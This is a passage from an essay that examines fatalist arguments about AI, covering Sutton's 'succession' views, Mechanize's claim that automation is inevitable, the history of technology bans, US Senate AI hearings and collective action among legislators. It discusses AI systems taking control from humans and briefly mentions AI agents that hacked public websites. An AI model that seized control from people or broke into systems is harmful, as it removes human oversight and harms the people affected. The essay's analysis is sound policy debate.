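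Sutton's own estimates give an idea of how much could depend on such changes. 金 (2026) reports in *经验时代”的ChatGPT时刻何时到来？* that in July 2026 Sutton put the chance that humans will understand intelligence at a deep level at 10 per cent by 2030 and 50 per cent by 2040. If we count to the end of each year, that is a little over 2 per cent a year until 2030 and nearly 6 per cent a year in the 2030s. If people managed to halve the yearly chance throughout, the chance by 2040 would be 29 per cent. If the yearly chance then stayed at that halved level, the overall chance would reach 50 per cent in about 2052, 12 years later than Sutton estimated. Many people alive today would spend those 12 years in a world that humans still controlled.

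Halving the yearly chance may not be feasible, and if cautious groups slow down, reckless ones might get there first. But the pace of AI research has varied before. Sutton took up his post in Alberta in 2003 during what he calls an AI winter, a period when funding and interest had dried up. According to Rifat, the panel Sutton joined in 2023 also agreed that technological progress can look inevitable even though history contains unforeseen downturns, and that individual decisions can have consequences.

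Sutton advises against trying to take charge of the outcome because he thinks it would probably backfire. That may be good advice, but an effort that backfires still changes the outcome, so his advice is a reason to look for better efforts, not to conclude that all efforts are useless.

### "In which case it should be embraced"

In *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk in Los Angeles, Sutton (2026) suggests seeing AI as a stage that the universe was bound to reach, "in which case it should be embraced" bravely and proudly. Even if AI is inevitable, it doesn't follow that we should embrace it, since something that is certain to happen can still be terrible, like an earthquake.

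Sutton does have separate reasons for pride. He divides the history of the universe into four stages, in which dust forms stars, stars make planets, planets give rise to life, and living things now create designed intelligence. He says living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas we will understand the minds we design and so be able to improve them. He also sees AI as the result of a very old human effort to understand the mind. Someone might share his admiration and still want to know what will happen to the people alive during the fourth stage.

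In Singapore in June 2025, Sutton called the development of AI an "unalloyed good". But three months later, he told Patel that succession could have good outcomes, less good ones and bad ones, which is much easier to defend. If the outcomes can vary that much, even someone who accepts his whole argument has a reason to care which one happens. *图灵奖得主vs人类学家* (巩, 2026), a news report on the Beijing debate, similarly describes his position as the belief that the trend is almost irreversible and the real question is how people take part in it.

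Sutton suggested that we can choose whether to regard AIs as our offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified. Patel replied that the Nazis were human too, and that we would be very worried about handing power to a future generation of Nazis. Sutton then said he was open to change because he thinks the present state of the world is pretty bad. Patel answered that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both change, and that a Russian unhappy with the tsar should still have asked what kind of change was on offer. I think both replies succeed. Being related to our successors doesn't make them good, and the bad state of the world doesn't show that a particular change would improve it.

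Sutton agreed that we should try to make the future good, but said we should not feel entitled to run it just because we were here first. He argued that our families and our own goals are much easier to control than the universe, and that people who insist the future must go their way will end up in conflict with others who want something different.

Patel suggested that raising children offers a middle way. It is reasonable for parents to teach their children good values, so that they behave decently if they ever become powerful, but not to decide that their son will be president and their daughter will run Intel. AI developers could likewise try to make AI systems honest and unwilling to carry out harmful requests, without planning the next hundred years. When Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone can agree on, Patel said he didn't think so, but that this doesn't stop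 people from giving their children a good education.

Patel has the stronger argument, because Sutton's point about limited control only counts against detailed plans for the future. But the comparison with children makes developers seem more able to shape AI than they are. Children inherit a great deal from their parents before any teaching starts, while the methods for giving AI systems particular values are still unreliable. In the Singapore lecture, Sutton proposed changing the world that AIs live in so that they find it natural to cooperate. This is also an attempt to influence what the successors will be like, and people could try it alongside giving AIs particular values.

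Sutton accepted that teaching general principles could make good outcomes more likely, and added that any change should be voluntary and not imposed on people. A change is voluntary only if refusing it makes a difference, just as a patient consents to an operation only if the surgeon would stop when the patient said no. A woman who declined to augment herself might well be left unaugmented. But if power goes to the most intelligent things whatever she decides, she would still lose her share of control without her consent.

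## Mechanize's claim that the future of AI is already written

In his forecast, Sutton assumes that if one group stops working on AI, others will carry on. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, defend a broader claim of the same kind with evidence from the history of technology. The three founded Mechanize, which makes simulated workplaces and training data for AI systems. Its goal is to fully automate the economy, according to the launch announcement that thezvi quotes in *You Better Mechanize*.

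Mechanize argues that physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed the rough course of civilisation. Humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order "regardless of what choices we make now". Mechanize compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley. Barriers, such as a ban on a technology, only delay the water from reaching the valley floor. For AI, the valley floor is a world in which machines do virtually all the work.

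This is fatalism about one outcome, but unlike the lazy argument, it comes with evidence.

### Inventions that several people made at once

Technologies depend on earlier ones. Nobody could invent the telescope before people knew how to grind lenses. Barnett and colleagues call this structure the "tech tree" and argue that people discover it rather than design it. One sign is that inventors working separately often produce the same thing at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way to make aluminium. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones.

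Societies that had no contact also came to resemble each other. The Spaniards who reached Mexico in 1519 met a civilisation that had developed separately for over 10,000 years. Yet both peoples irrigated their fields, laid out cities in grids, used currency and had kings, nobles, tax officials and professional armies.

Simultaneous invention is good evidence that no single inventor was necessary. If Bell had never worked on the telephone, Americans would still have had telephones, just as the sick man would still have had a doctor if his brother had called one. It is much weaker evidence that a whole society can't prevent an invention. Bell and Gray both worked in a country that granted patents and had telegraph companies that wanted better equipment, and nobody was trying to stop either of them.

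Lists of such cases don't show how common they are either. Clancy notes in *How common is independent discovery?* that their compilers don't survey ideas in general, so the lists prove only that several people can have the same idea. According to *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Clancy tentatively puts the rate at 2 to 3 per cent for scientific discoveries, and the chance that somebody reinvents a given invention within the next decade at about 8 per cent. If that 8 per cent applied in every decade, the chance of a second inventor would take about 83 years to reach one half.

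Barnett and colleagues could reply that such figures understate how replaceable inventors are, because people stop looking for something once they hear it exists. That seems right, especially for AI, where thousands of researchers work on similar problems. Barnett and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed for a model like GPT-4 became available in about 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

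Allan Dafoe, who wrote his doctoral thesis on technological determinism and now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, made a similar argument in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The basic ideas behind neural networks were not useful until computing was cheap enough. After that, any PhD student could experiment, so somebody was likely to make the breakthrough soon. This is a good reason to think that AI methods arrive within a fairly narrow window. But the timing of that window depends on how much people invest in chips, which governments can affect.

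In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago (2025), who co-founded a company that builds AI for individual users, describes technologies that went unused, undeveloped or forgotten for a very long time. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but not on carts. The Greeks built a geared astronomical calculator in the second century BCE, and nobody built anything comparably complex until at least the fourteenth century. The Romans had an excellent concrete that later builders forgot how to make.

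Barnett and colleagues claim only that things happen *roughly* the same way, and they could say that wheels were less useful without horses or oxen. (Drago replies that the Aztecs could still have used wheelbarrows.) They could also say that all these technologies became widespread in the end. Drago calls this defence unfalsifiable, and it's true that no delay can refute a claim about what will happen eventually. But we can have good reasons for such a claim, as we do for saying that an old boiler will fail some day. The long gaps count more heavily against their claim that invention follows quickly once the conditions are right.

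### Telling delay from prevention

People have restrained some technologies, such as nuclear power. Barnett and colleagues argue that governments could restrict it because coal, oil and gas do the same job at a similar price. They argue that the real test is whether people can restrain a technology that has no good substitute and gives a quick, overwhelming advantage to anyone who adopts it. Countries built nuclear weapons despite international efforts to limit them. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printing but failed to contain Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption but gave up within about five years as the software spread over the internet.

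Most of these examples are about the spread of something that already existed and was easy to copy. A smuggler needs only a drawing, whereas a company that wants to train a leading AI model needs huge numbers of specialised chips. The printing example doesn't even show that a ban on a technology failed, since the monarchies objected to what people printed.

Nuclear weapons are a better comparison, and the record on limiting them is mixed. Eighty years after the first test, nine states have them. Borretti (2026) notes in *On Inevitability* that Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland once wanted them too. But a defender of Mechanize has a strong argument that the cases differ, because limiting a weapon to nine owners is a great success if the danger grows with the number of owners, whereas a single developer might be enough to automate the economy.

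Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, reviews a wider range of bans and finds that none was completely effective. Bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when there is a single point of decision and enforcement. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, when the incentives are strong, or when many parties are involved. Leading AI models now need huge data centres, which makes a ban easier, but many companies and several governments badly want them. As computing gets cheaper, the infrastructure may become less of an obstacle to building them.

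Barnett and colleagues accept that human cloning "appears to be a genuine counterexample". They reply that clones would take decades to give anyone a competitive advantage, and that cloning has been feasible for only about one generation, so we can learn little from its absence. Sandberg likewise attributes the success of the cloning bans to low demand.

Suppose that a ban that only delays a technology has a 2 per cent chance of being broken each year, and that a ban that prevents the technology is never broken. A delaying ban then has a 0.98³⁰, or 55 per cent, chance of lasting 30 years. Someone who began by thinking the two kinds of ban equally likely should, after seeing a ban last 30 years, put the probability of prevention at 1 ÷ (1 + 0.55), or about 65 per cent. So Barnett and colleagues are right that 30 years is weak evidence. After 200 years the figure would be about 98 per cent.

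Even then the evidence could mislead, because the yearly chance can change. Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who brought the country's gunmakers together and paid them not to make guns. (Historians dispute how completely the Japanese gave up firearms.) Dafoe says the policy lasted roughly 200 years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannons and promised to return with more. Japan began to industrialise soon afterwards. A historian writing in 1850 might have concluded that Japan had prevented modern weapons, when it had only delayed them.

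We would learn more from studying many restrained technologies together than from waiting to see how long one ban lasts. If ten separate bans on sufficiently tempting technologies each lasted 30 years, that would be strong evidence that bans can work. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) describes a surprising number of strategically promising technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, though many people at the time thought them inevitable. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* summarises case studies of geoengineering, nuclear power and trials that deliberately infect volunteers. But AI Impacts also has a longer list of possible cases, many of them marked as not yet investigated.

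It is hard to judge how tempting a technology was. Drago complains that on Mechanize's account, anything people chose not to build must not have offered a decisive advantage. To avoid this circularity, a historian would have to use estimates that generals, investors and engineers made before anyone knew whether the restraint would last. Cases in which several rivals could have built the technology would be especially useful, because any of them could have gained by building it while the others held back. It would also matter whether the restraint lasted as the technology became cheaper.

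The answer can also depend on how one describes the technology. Sandberg counts the restriction of consumer digital audio tape as a success, because the music industry kept machines that could make perfect copies away from most buyers. A few years later, people were making perfect copies with recordable CDs and computer files. So the industry prevented digital tape from becoming a household technology but only delayed cheap, perfect copying.

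### Many routes to one valley

Full automation would be a simple outcome, in Chrysippus's sense, if every route led to it, as every route leads to Socrates' death on Sedley's reading. Mechanize's comparison to a stream at least suggests why the routes would meet. Water runs downhill, and similarly, if someone blocks one route to a profitable technology, somebody else can still pursue the profit.

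Dafoe describes how military and economic competition could make this happen. He is replying to historians who reject determinism and say that technology only opens a door and forces nobody through it. He argues that many groups can ignore a new technology, but if one group uses it to gain an advantage, the others must eventually adopt it or lose resources to that group.

This makes adoption close to inevitable for one group among rivals, but not for all of them together, because the pressure on each comes from what the others do. Perry could force Japan to change because the United States had not made the same choice as Japan. Under a worldwide restriction on AI, no outside power would be left to apply that pressure unless somebody broke the restriction in secret. Full automation could therefore be a simple outcome relative to anything one country does, but not relative to what all the major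 powers could do together. Dafoe adds that military competition has declined in the modern era, though he thinks it still has force.

Even a single group can sometimes hold out. Keller's *Water Above the Ocean* agrees with Barnett and colleagues that technology shapes societies, but points out that a great deal of water is not at the bottom of the sea. Some is in mountain lakes, and some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years. Similarly, the Amish still live without much modern technology, and Thailand still has a king. Barnett and colleagues could answer that the Amish survive because a powerful modern country protects them, and that a rival state would treat them less kindly.

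People can also change the incentives that shape technology. Drago's example is renewable energy, which couldn't compete with fossil fuels for a long time. Then governments subsidised it, manufacturers learned to make the equipment more cheaply, and it became competitive. Drago hopes AI that helps people work could, in the same way, come to compete with AI that replaces them. It would have more customers, and they might provide quicker feedback than large companies do.

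The obvious reply is that renewables succeeded because electricity from wind is as good as electricity from coal, whereas an AI system that needs a human helper, Barnett and colleagues argue, will always be at a disadvantage. A person with a vacuum cleaner can clean only the room they are in, but a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. This argument is strong for the long run and for jobs in which customers care only about the result. Drago admits that nobody knows whether the alternative would work. But if governments taxed automated work heavily enough, AI that helps workers could remain cheaper than AI that replaces them, even if replacing them were technically better. The incentives that determine the outcome therefore depend partly on laws.

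Other critics argue that accidents and individual decisions can change history. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. If he had reported it as genuine, a nuclear war might have followed and prevented today's automation of office work. Dafoe answers this kind of argument by comparing history to the sea. Wind and thrown stones make waves, but they don't explain the tides. In the same way, a close study of individual decisions can miss the large forces that shape history in the long run.

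The comparison with tides works best over many events, because the waves average out. AI might transform the economy only once, and within a few decades, so a single government's mistake or a single discovery could affect the result before anything averages out. Some critics also hope that humanity will learn to act together well enough to choose which technologies to develop. That may be possible, but it could take centuries, so Barnett and colleagues can easily reply that it would come too late for AI.

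Sandberg discusses a more careful general claim, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's technology completion conjecture. It holds that people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological effort does not effectively cease. This condition makes it a claim about co-fated outcomes. The conjecture is also about capabilities, so it could be true even if people never gave most jobs to machines that could do them.

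### From automated work to AI succession

Full automation, in which machines do every job, could happen without AI succeeding humanity if people kept the power to give AI systems orders and switch them off. Succession is about who has control, and a hotel owner who never cleans a room can still decide who gets one.

One way to bridge the gap is to extend Mechanize's argument about cleaning to decision-making. If AI systems became better at running companies, a firm whose directors had to approve every plan would be slower than a rival that let its systems act alone. Competition would then push people out of management as well as manual work, and perhaps out of government and military command.

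This is a serious argument, but it is weaker than the one about cleaning. Few people mind who vacuums a hotel room, but people often value control for its own sake, so an owner might accept lower profits to keep a veto. Governments could also require human approval of important decisions. If the rule applied to every competitor, nobody would gain by skipping approval, though governments would still have to worry about rivals abroad.

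Full automation might also lead to AI succession by taking away people's bargaining power. Keller and Borretti both fear that a state that no longer needed its citizens' work would have less reason to treat them well, and Drago compares such a state to countries that live on oil money. If they are right, full automation could leave most people powerless. But the people who owned the machines would still be in control, at least at first. AI succession would happen only if they then handed their own decisions over to AI or lost control of it. Barnett and colleagues' historical evidence doesn't bear directly on whether this last step is inevitable.

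### "Accelerate the inevitable"

Although the lazy argument concludes that effort is pointless, Barnett and colleagues end with a job advertisement: "Want to help accelerate the inevitable? We're hiring software engineers." Besiroglu told the New York Times that Mechanize wanted a fully automated economy "as fast as possible", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *New AI Startup Wants to Take Your Job 'as Fast as Possible'*.

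They can consistently say this because they think only the outcome, full automation, is fixed. They accept that barriers can delay it and think engineers can bring it forward. In Chrysippus's terms, its arrival by a particular date is co-fated with what people do. Otherwise Mechanize's hiring would be pointless by the lazy argument, and so would Sutton's laboratory.

Drago thinks the advertisement shows that they don't truly believe their cause is inevitable, because anyone who did wouldn't need to do anything for it. He compares them to Karl Marx, who predicted a workers' revolution and wrote a pamphlet to bring one about, and to John Calvin, who preached constantly although he thought God had already chosen whom to save.

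This objection fails. Marx thought that a society couldn't skip the birth pangs of the next one but could shorten them. Calvin thought that God saved people partly through preaching, much as Chrysippus thought that the doctor and the recovery were fated together. A person can work for something they consider certain, either because their work is part of how it will happen or because they want it to happen sooner.

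However, if effort can change dates, it can also change the order in which technologies arrive. Suppose full automation would arrive in 2050 and a reliable way of controlling advanced AI in 2045. If Mechanize and others brought automation forward by ten years without speeding up control methods, automation would come first. The order stays the same only if every technology moves by a similar amount or if the gaps between them are longer than any shift people can cause. Barnett and colleagues don't show that either condition holds.

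The order in which technologies arrive can matter a great deal, even if they all arrive eventually. Sandberg imagines a history in which people developed vaccines before they began crossing oceans, which could have spared the Americas terrible epidemics. Dafoe warns that deliberately changing the order is harder. Someone has to find a choice between two feasible paths that the market would not have made the same way, and then predict which path would turn out better. But some cases are fairly clear, such as Dafoe's example of the seat belt, which inventors could have had ready before the car.

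Barnett and colleagues say that the only real choice is whether to hasten automation ourselves or wait for others to do it. But if others would automate the economy just as soon without Mechanize, Mechanize doesn't speed up the medical cures its founders hope for. If Mechanize does make automation happen sooner, its founders are partly responsible for whatever follows from the earlier date, including the harm. Keller similarly complains that people who speed things up should not pretend to be "innocent agents of gravity".

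### "Eventually" and "now"

Borretti objects to the common argument about AI that since something will happen eventually, we may as well do it today. He compares it to saying, "I'm going to die someday, so why not today?" *The inevitability fetish*, an essay by jodi7768, separates three claims that people often conflate: that we can't stop AI, that we shouldn't stop it, and that we should extend it as fast as we can. Most people accept the first claim about death but not the other two.

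Barnett and colleagues also argue that full automation is desirable, because it would bring great wealth, longer lives and perhaps an end to chronic pain. Their case for hastening automation depends mostly on this argument. If an event is inevitable, people can't avoid it for ever, but they may still be able to hasten or delay it. They should usually want it sooner if it is good and later if it is bad.

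Mechanize's founders spend only a few paragraphs on whether full automation would be good. Drago quotes an earlier estimate by Barnett that human wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. Wages are not the only source of income, and the founders have answered that governments already redistribute money on a massive scale and that most people would end up far richer. This could well happen, but it depends on governments continuing to redistribute money when workers have much less bargaining power. Someone who doubts that has a reason to prefer delay, even if they agree that automation is inevitable.

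The date also affects how the event happens. Keller thinks that the British Empire was bound to break up, but notes that Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, whereas Indian independence displaced millions of people and led to hundreds of thousands of deaths. Moving faster gives a society less time to prepare. But Keller wants self-driving cars soon, because people die each year that they are delayed.

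Borretti proposes to clear up the confusion by attaching a number of years to the word "inevitable". An outcome is "*n*-inevitable" if it is bound to happen within *n* years. Someone who calls superintelligence inevitable then has to say whether they mean within 10 years or a million, and can't use evidence about a million years to support a conclusion about this decade.

Full automation is *n*-inevitable only if it would arrive within *n* years even if people did everything they could to slow it down. So the smallest *n* is the longest delay people could achieve. It might be 20 years or 300, and Barnett and colleagues don't estimate it. The delays in their examples range from about five years for encryption to several decades for British machinery, and the delay in Dafoe's Japanese example lasted about two centuries.

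Borretti denies that superintelligence is 10-inevitable, because so few people can build it. He says there are in effect two leading AI companies, both in one city, and that they need hundreds of billions of dollars to make small advances. This probably exaggerates the concentration, since Google also builds leading models and the best Chinese developers are only months behind. Still, a few companies that depend on huge data centres are much easier to regulate than thousands of people with laptops.

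Some of his other arguments are less convincing. He answers the claim that AI is too valuable to give up by saying that humanity wouldn't receive the benefits. But the companies building it expect to benefit, at least for a while, and that expectation drives the race. He also says that the United States and China could cooperate because neither wants to destroy itself. A shared interest makes an agreement possible, but each side would still need a way to check that the other was keeping to it.

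The longest achievable delay can also shrink while people argue about it. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), governments may lose the ability to restrain AI development unless they act deliberately to keep it, even if they later agree that restraint is necessary. As AI chips spread to more countries and companies race to automate AI research, restraint might become impossible, or possible only with great sacrifice. Nobody knows how many chips or how capable a system it would take to reach that point, so governments might recognize it only after passing it.

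## The US Senate's AI hearings: inevitability as a reason not to legislate

If governments can lose the ability to restrain AI while they argue about it, it matters whether legislators believe they still have that ability. In 2023 and 2024, a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee held six hearings called "Oversight of AI". Leach (2026) studied all of them in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, covering about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Eight of the witnesses came from technology companies, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic.

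Leach chose these early hearings because the political theorist Langdon Winner had argued that people have the most freedom to shape a technology when they first introduce it, before investment and habit fix their choices. Leach listed who testified and whom they worked for, marked passages of one to six lines that expressed a general idea about AI, and grouped them into themes. Three themes recurred: AI will bring tremendous benefits, AI is inevitable, and the American companies building it serve the national interest.

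The study illustrates these themes with quotations but does not count how often they appear. It is good evidence that witnesses and some senators talked about AI as unavoidable, but it can't show how many of them believed this or whether the belief changed anyone's vote.

### The genie and the gold rush

William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker NVIDIA, told the third hearing that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". Anyone could read the published algorithms, he said, and send AI software around the world at the press of a button. Senator Cory Booker had used the same image at the first hearing. Sam Altman of OpenAI told senators that his company could either give society time to get used to the technology or build a very powerful system in secret and release it all at once. Leach objects that these options differ only in when and how the system is released, and that both assume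 OpenAI will build it.

Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, is the most important senator in the study. At the second hearing, in July 2023, he mentioned experts who wanted to pause AI development and said, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared the situation to a gold rush in the Wild West, with no rules and few law enforcers. Two of the witnesses at that hearing, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed the open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

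Leach concludes that industry witnesses used inevitability to argue that limiting the spread of AI was neither possible nor desirable, and that this idea led Blumenthal to expect no law that would slow or meaningfully shape AI. The full record supports only part of this conclusion.

Dally's written statement, *Testimony of Bill Dally* (2023), uses the image of a genie out of the bottle to argue that rules will work only if every major power takes part. He also accepted licensing for AI services in high-risk sectors. His argument concerns what one country can achieve alone, and it rests partly on his statement that no nation controls a "chokepoint" in AI development. That statement is doubtful, because Dario Amodei of Anthropic had told the same subcommittee seven weeks earlier that chip production had bottlenecks and that a very large fraction of the chips passed through Taiwan at some stage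 (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-108*, official transcript). Dally also worked for a company that would lose sales if governments used those bottlenecks.

Blumenthal thought a pause was futile, but he didn't think all limits were. He made his remark about a pause while talking about training American workers, and later in the same session he discussed a national body that would license AI companies. His office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence* quotes him as wanting to write "real laws, enforceable laws". In September 2023 he said, "Make no mistake, there will be regulation," at the hearing recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025), and he hoped for legislation by the end of that year. At the last hearing, in September 2024, he thought the testimony had shown that "the horse was not out of the barn",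 though he feared that Congress would do too little too late, according to the transcript in Tech Policy Press' *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI*.

The hearings were also about AI development in general, not succession. Dally called uncontrollable artificial general intelligence "science fiction" and said that humans would always decide how much power to give AI. Someone could accept all his remarks about the genie and still expect humans to stay in charge for ever.

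Other writers have found similar language elsewhere. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compared essays that Altman and Amodei published in 2024 and found that both present the arrival of human-level AI as the next stage of history. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, argue that people who fear AI, people who want to speed it up and people who criticise its present harms all treat its course as predetermined. Their evidence is one text from each group, and it fits the argument badly. The text representing fear calls for an international halt or strict regulation, and the critics want communities to be able to refuse harmful systems. Neither demand would make sense if the course of AI were predetermined.

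### What Congress and the White House did next

In July 2023 the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies. That October President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Republican-led Congress that followed mostly promoted AI and declined to pass laws restricting it, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026).

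Members of Congress did write many proposals. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. A September Senate draft would also override state laws, but would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

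In the same month, Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley demanded a vote on their bill for a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes their warning that Congress could not delay "much longer". The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, signalled that the House would not act before its six-week recess. Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax and promised in the same post that AI "will not be stopped" during his term. By late September, the only measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was a "relatively toothless" one about electricity costs, according to *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026).

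The Democrats then won control of the Congress that begins in January 2027. They are planning many bills and argue that the growth of AI demands action, as the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) reports. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any new law will have to survive the veto of a president whose administration wants light regulation.

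So far, Blumenthal has been right that there would be no pause and wrong that Congress would regulate AI soon. Neither result shows that Congress was unable to act.

### The lazy argument in a legislature

Nobody at the hearings said that legislating was pointless because the future was already fixed. But if a legislator did reason from the inevitability of AI to leaving it alone, the argument would look like this:

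1. If AI is going to develop without limits, it will do so whether or not Congress acts.
2. If AI development is going to be limited, it will be limited whether or not Congress acts.
3. Either AI is going to develop without limits or it is not.
4. Therefore there is no point in Congress acting.

Chrysippus's reply to the sick man applies almost word for word. Any limits on AI will probably come partly because legislatures pass them, so the limits are co-fated with the legislation. If AI develops without limits, one reason may be that Congress did nothing.

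In his gold rush remarks, Blumenthal said that there would be no pause because there were no rules and hardly anyone to enforce them. That was a fair description of 2023, but the senators in the room could write the rules. A forecast that Congress won't act may be accurate, but Congress can't use it as a reason for not acting, because the forecast is about Congress's own choice.

Trump's promise that AI would not be stopped is a special case because he can veto bills that would stop it. The promise is therefore partly a forecast and partly a decision. It is strong evidence of what is likely to happen while he is president, but it doesn't show what would happen if he changed his mind.

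The reply does not refute Dally's argument. He thought American rules would fail without the other major powers. If he is right, Congress has good reason to doubt that a purely American limit would work, and reason to seek an international agreement, as Dally recommended.

Forecasts of inaction can also help cause it. Barkett draws on sociologists who study how promises about a technology attract money and talent, which make the promises more likely to come true. In the same way, a senator who hears from a committee chairman that a pause won't happen has less reason to spend time proposing one. Nobody has measured this effect in the Senate, and it may have been small.

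### "Which we cannot stop at this point"

*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) reports a remark that does concern succession. An employee of a big AI laboratory told Teslo that he expected AI to rule humanity permanently. He didn't want this, but he could see no other option once superintelligence existed, "which we cannot stop at this point". Teslo writes that he said it as casually as people state facts about the tides, and added that his greatest fear was that everyone might die. This is one anonymous remark, but Teslo, who had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier, found that such thinking was not unusual there.

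The comparison with tides is Teslo's, and it shows what is odd about the employee's remark. Tides come in without anyone's work, but the employee is helping to build the thing he says cannot be stopped, so its arrival is co-fated with the work he and his colleagues do.

He could object that his own resignation would stop nothing, and he is probably right, since his laboratory would hire someone else. But he said "we", which could mean anything from his team to everyone alive, and the claim gets harder to defend as the group gets larger. "At this point" also implies that people could have stopped it earlier, so he would need to explain what has changed.

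### Co-fated with whose action?

Chrysippus's reply has a gap, because an outcome can be co-fated with human action without being co-fated with my own action. The sick man's recovery depends on a call to the doctor, which he can make himself. But Milo's wrestling match also depends on his opponent, and if the opponent stays at home, Milo can't make the match happen.

All 100 senators together decide whether the Senate passes a bill, and a group of them can affect the outcome far more than one senator alone. Most legislation needs 60 votes to pass the Senate. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 99 senators has a 55 per cent chance of supporting a bill, independently of the others. The hundredth senator's vote matters only if exactly 59 of them support it, which has about a 5 per cent chance. Now suppose instead that 20 senators agree to vote together, while the other 80 decide as before.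 The bill has almost no chance if the 20 vote no and about an 84 per cent chance if they vote yes.

Even the single senator has an influence of about five percentage points, as much as the shelter had in the air raid. But real senators mostly follow their parties. When the parties have already settled a bill between them, one vote may have almost no influence, and a senator who says so in that case is correct.

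Each member of a group can be right that acting alone would achieve nothing, even when the group could succeed by acting together. For example, 60 senators might each be willing to vote for a pause if they thought it could pass. If each believes that the other 59 won't vote for it, none of them will propose it, although together they could pass the bill.

One remedy is a conditional promise, in which each senator agrees to support the bill only if 59 others do. Senators risk very little by making it, because it doesn't bind them unless the bill has 60 supporters. Some American states have made a similar promise to give their electors to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once the states in the agreement control a majority of the electors. Countries that fear being the only one to restrain AI could make similar promises.

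A boycott has a different structure. Someone who cancels a $20-a-month chatbot subscription costs the company $240 a year, and a million people who cancel cost it $240 million. The large loss is the sum of the small ones, so each cancellation must make some difference to the company's income. The company might still ignore any loss below, say, $100 million. In that case most individual cancellations would not affect what the company does, but a few would, and no one would know which.

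A person can sometimes rightly say, "It makes no difference what I do." But that has to be true of everything they could do, including persuading other people, not just of casting one vote or leaving one job. A lab employee can do more than resign. In September 2026, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke publicly about the existential risks of their own products. Solender reports that several new bipartisan efforts to regulate AI appeared within a week, and that the warnings revived older bills. No law followed before the recess, and the senators' letter also cited AI agents that had hacked into public websites, so the employees were not solely responsible for the response. Still, that week makes it hard to conclude that nothing an employee does can matter.

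Even a tiny influence can be worth using when the future of eight billion people is at stake. But people are very bad at telling a one-in-a-million chance from no chance, and they could usually spend their time on something that would certainly help somebody.

### Fate as an excuse

People appeal to fate when deciding whether to act, and also afterwards, to avoid blame. The Roman writer Aulus Gellius reports in his *Attic Nights* (second century CE) that Chrysippus objected to this second use. In Ferreira's translation, Chrysippus says that we should not put up with wrongdoers who, once caught, take refuge in the necessity of fate "as in the asylum of a shrine" and blame it instead of their own recklessness. His reason is that the harm came from their own impulses and way of thinking.

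The comparison with a shrine is a good one because Greeks thought it sacrilege to drag a fugitive out of a sanctuary, guilty or not. Fate would likewise protect everyone equally, so it cannot distinguish the guilty from the innocent. It would also protect the people who do the punishing. According to an ancient story, when a slave whom Zeno was beating for theft pleaded that he had been fated to steal, Zeno replied that he had been fated to be beaten too.

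An engineer might say, "If I hadn't built it, somebody else would have." This may be true, and it isn't quite an appeal to fate. But it says more about whether refusing would have prevented the outcome than about whether the engineer is responsible. Each of eight soldiers in a firing squad can correctly say that the prisoner would have died without his shot, but he still fired. People who judge actions only by their results may think this clears him, though most people would want to know why he agreed to take part.

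People at AI companies often give the better defence that if they don't build powerful AI, more reckless people will do it worse. Whether or not this is right, it implies that their work makes a difference, so they can't consistently combine it with the excuse that nothing they do matters.

### Yudkowsky's bits

Someone can think that failure is nearly certain without reasoning like the fatalist. On April Fools' Day 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a mostly serious post announcing a "Death With Dignity" strategy. He argued that humanity was not going to solve the problem of aligning AI with human purposes, and that even doubling its chance of survival would leave that chance at roughly zero. But he didn't conclude that people should stop working on the problem. He proposed to score their efforts by how much they raise the log odds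 of survival, a measure he called "dignity".

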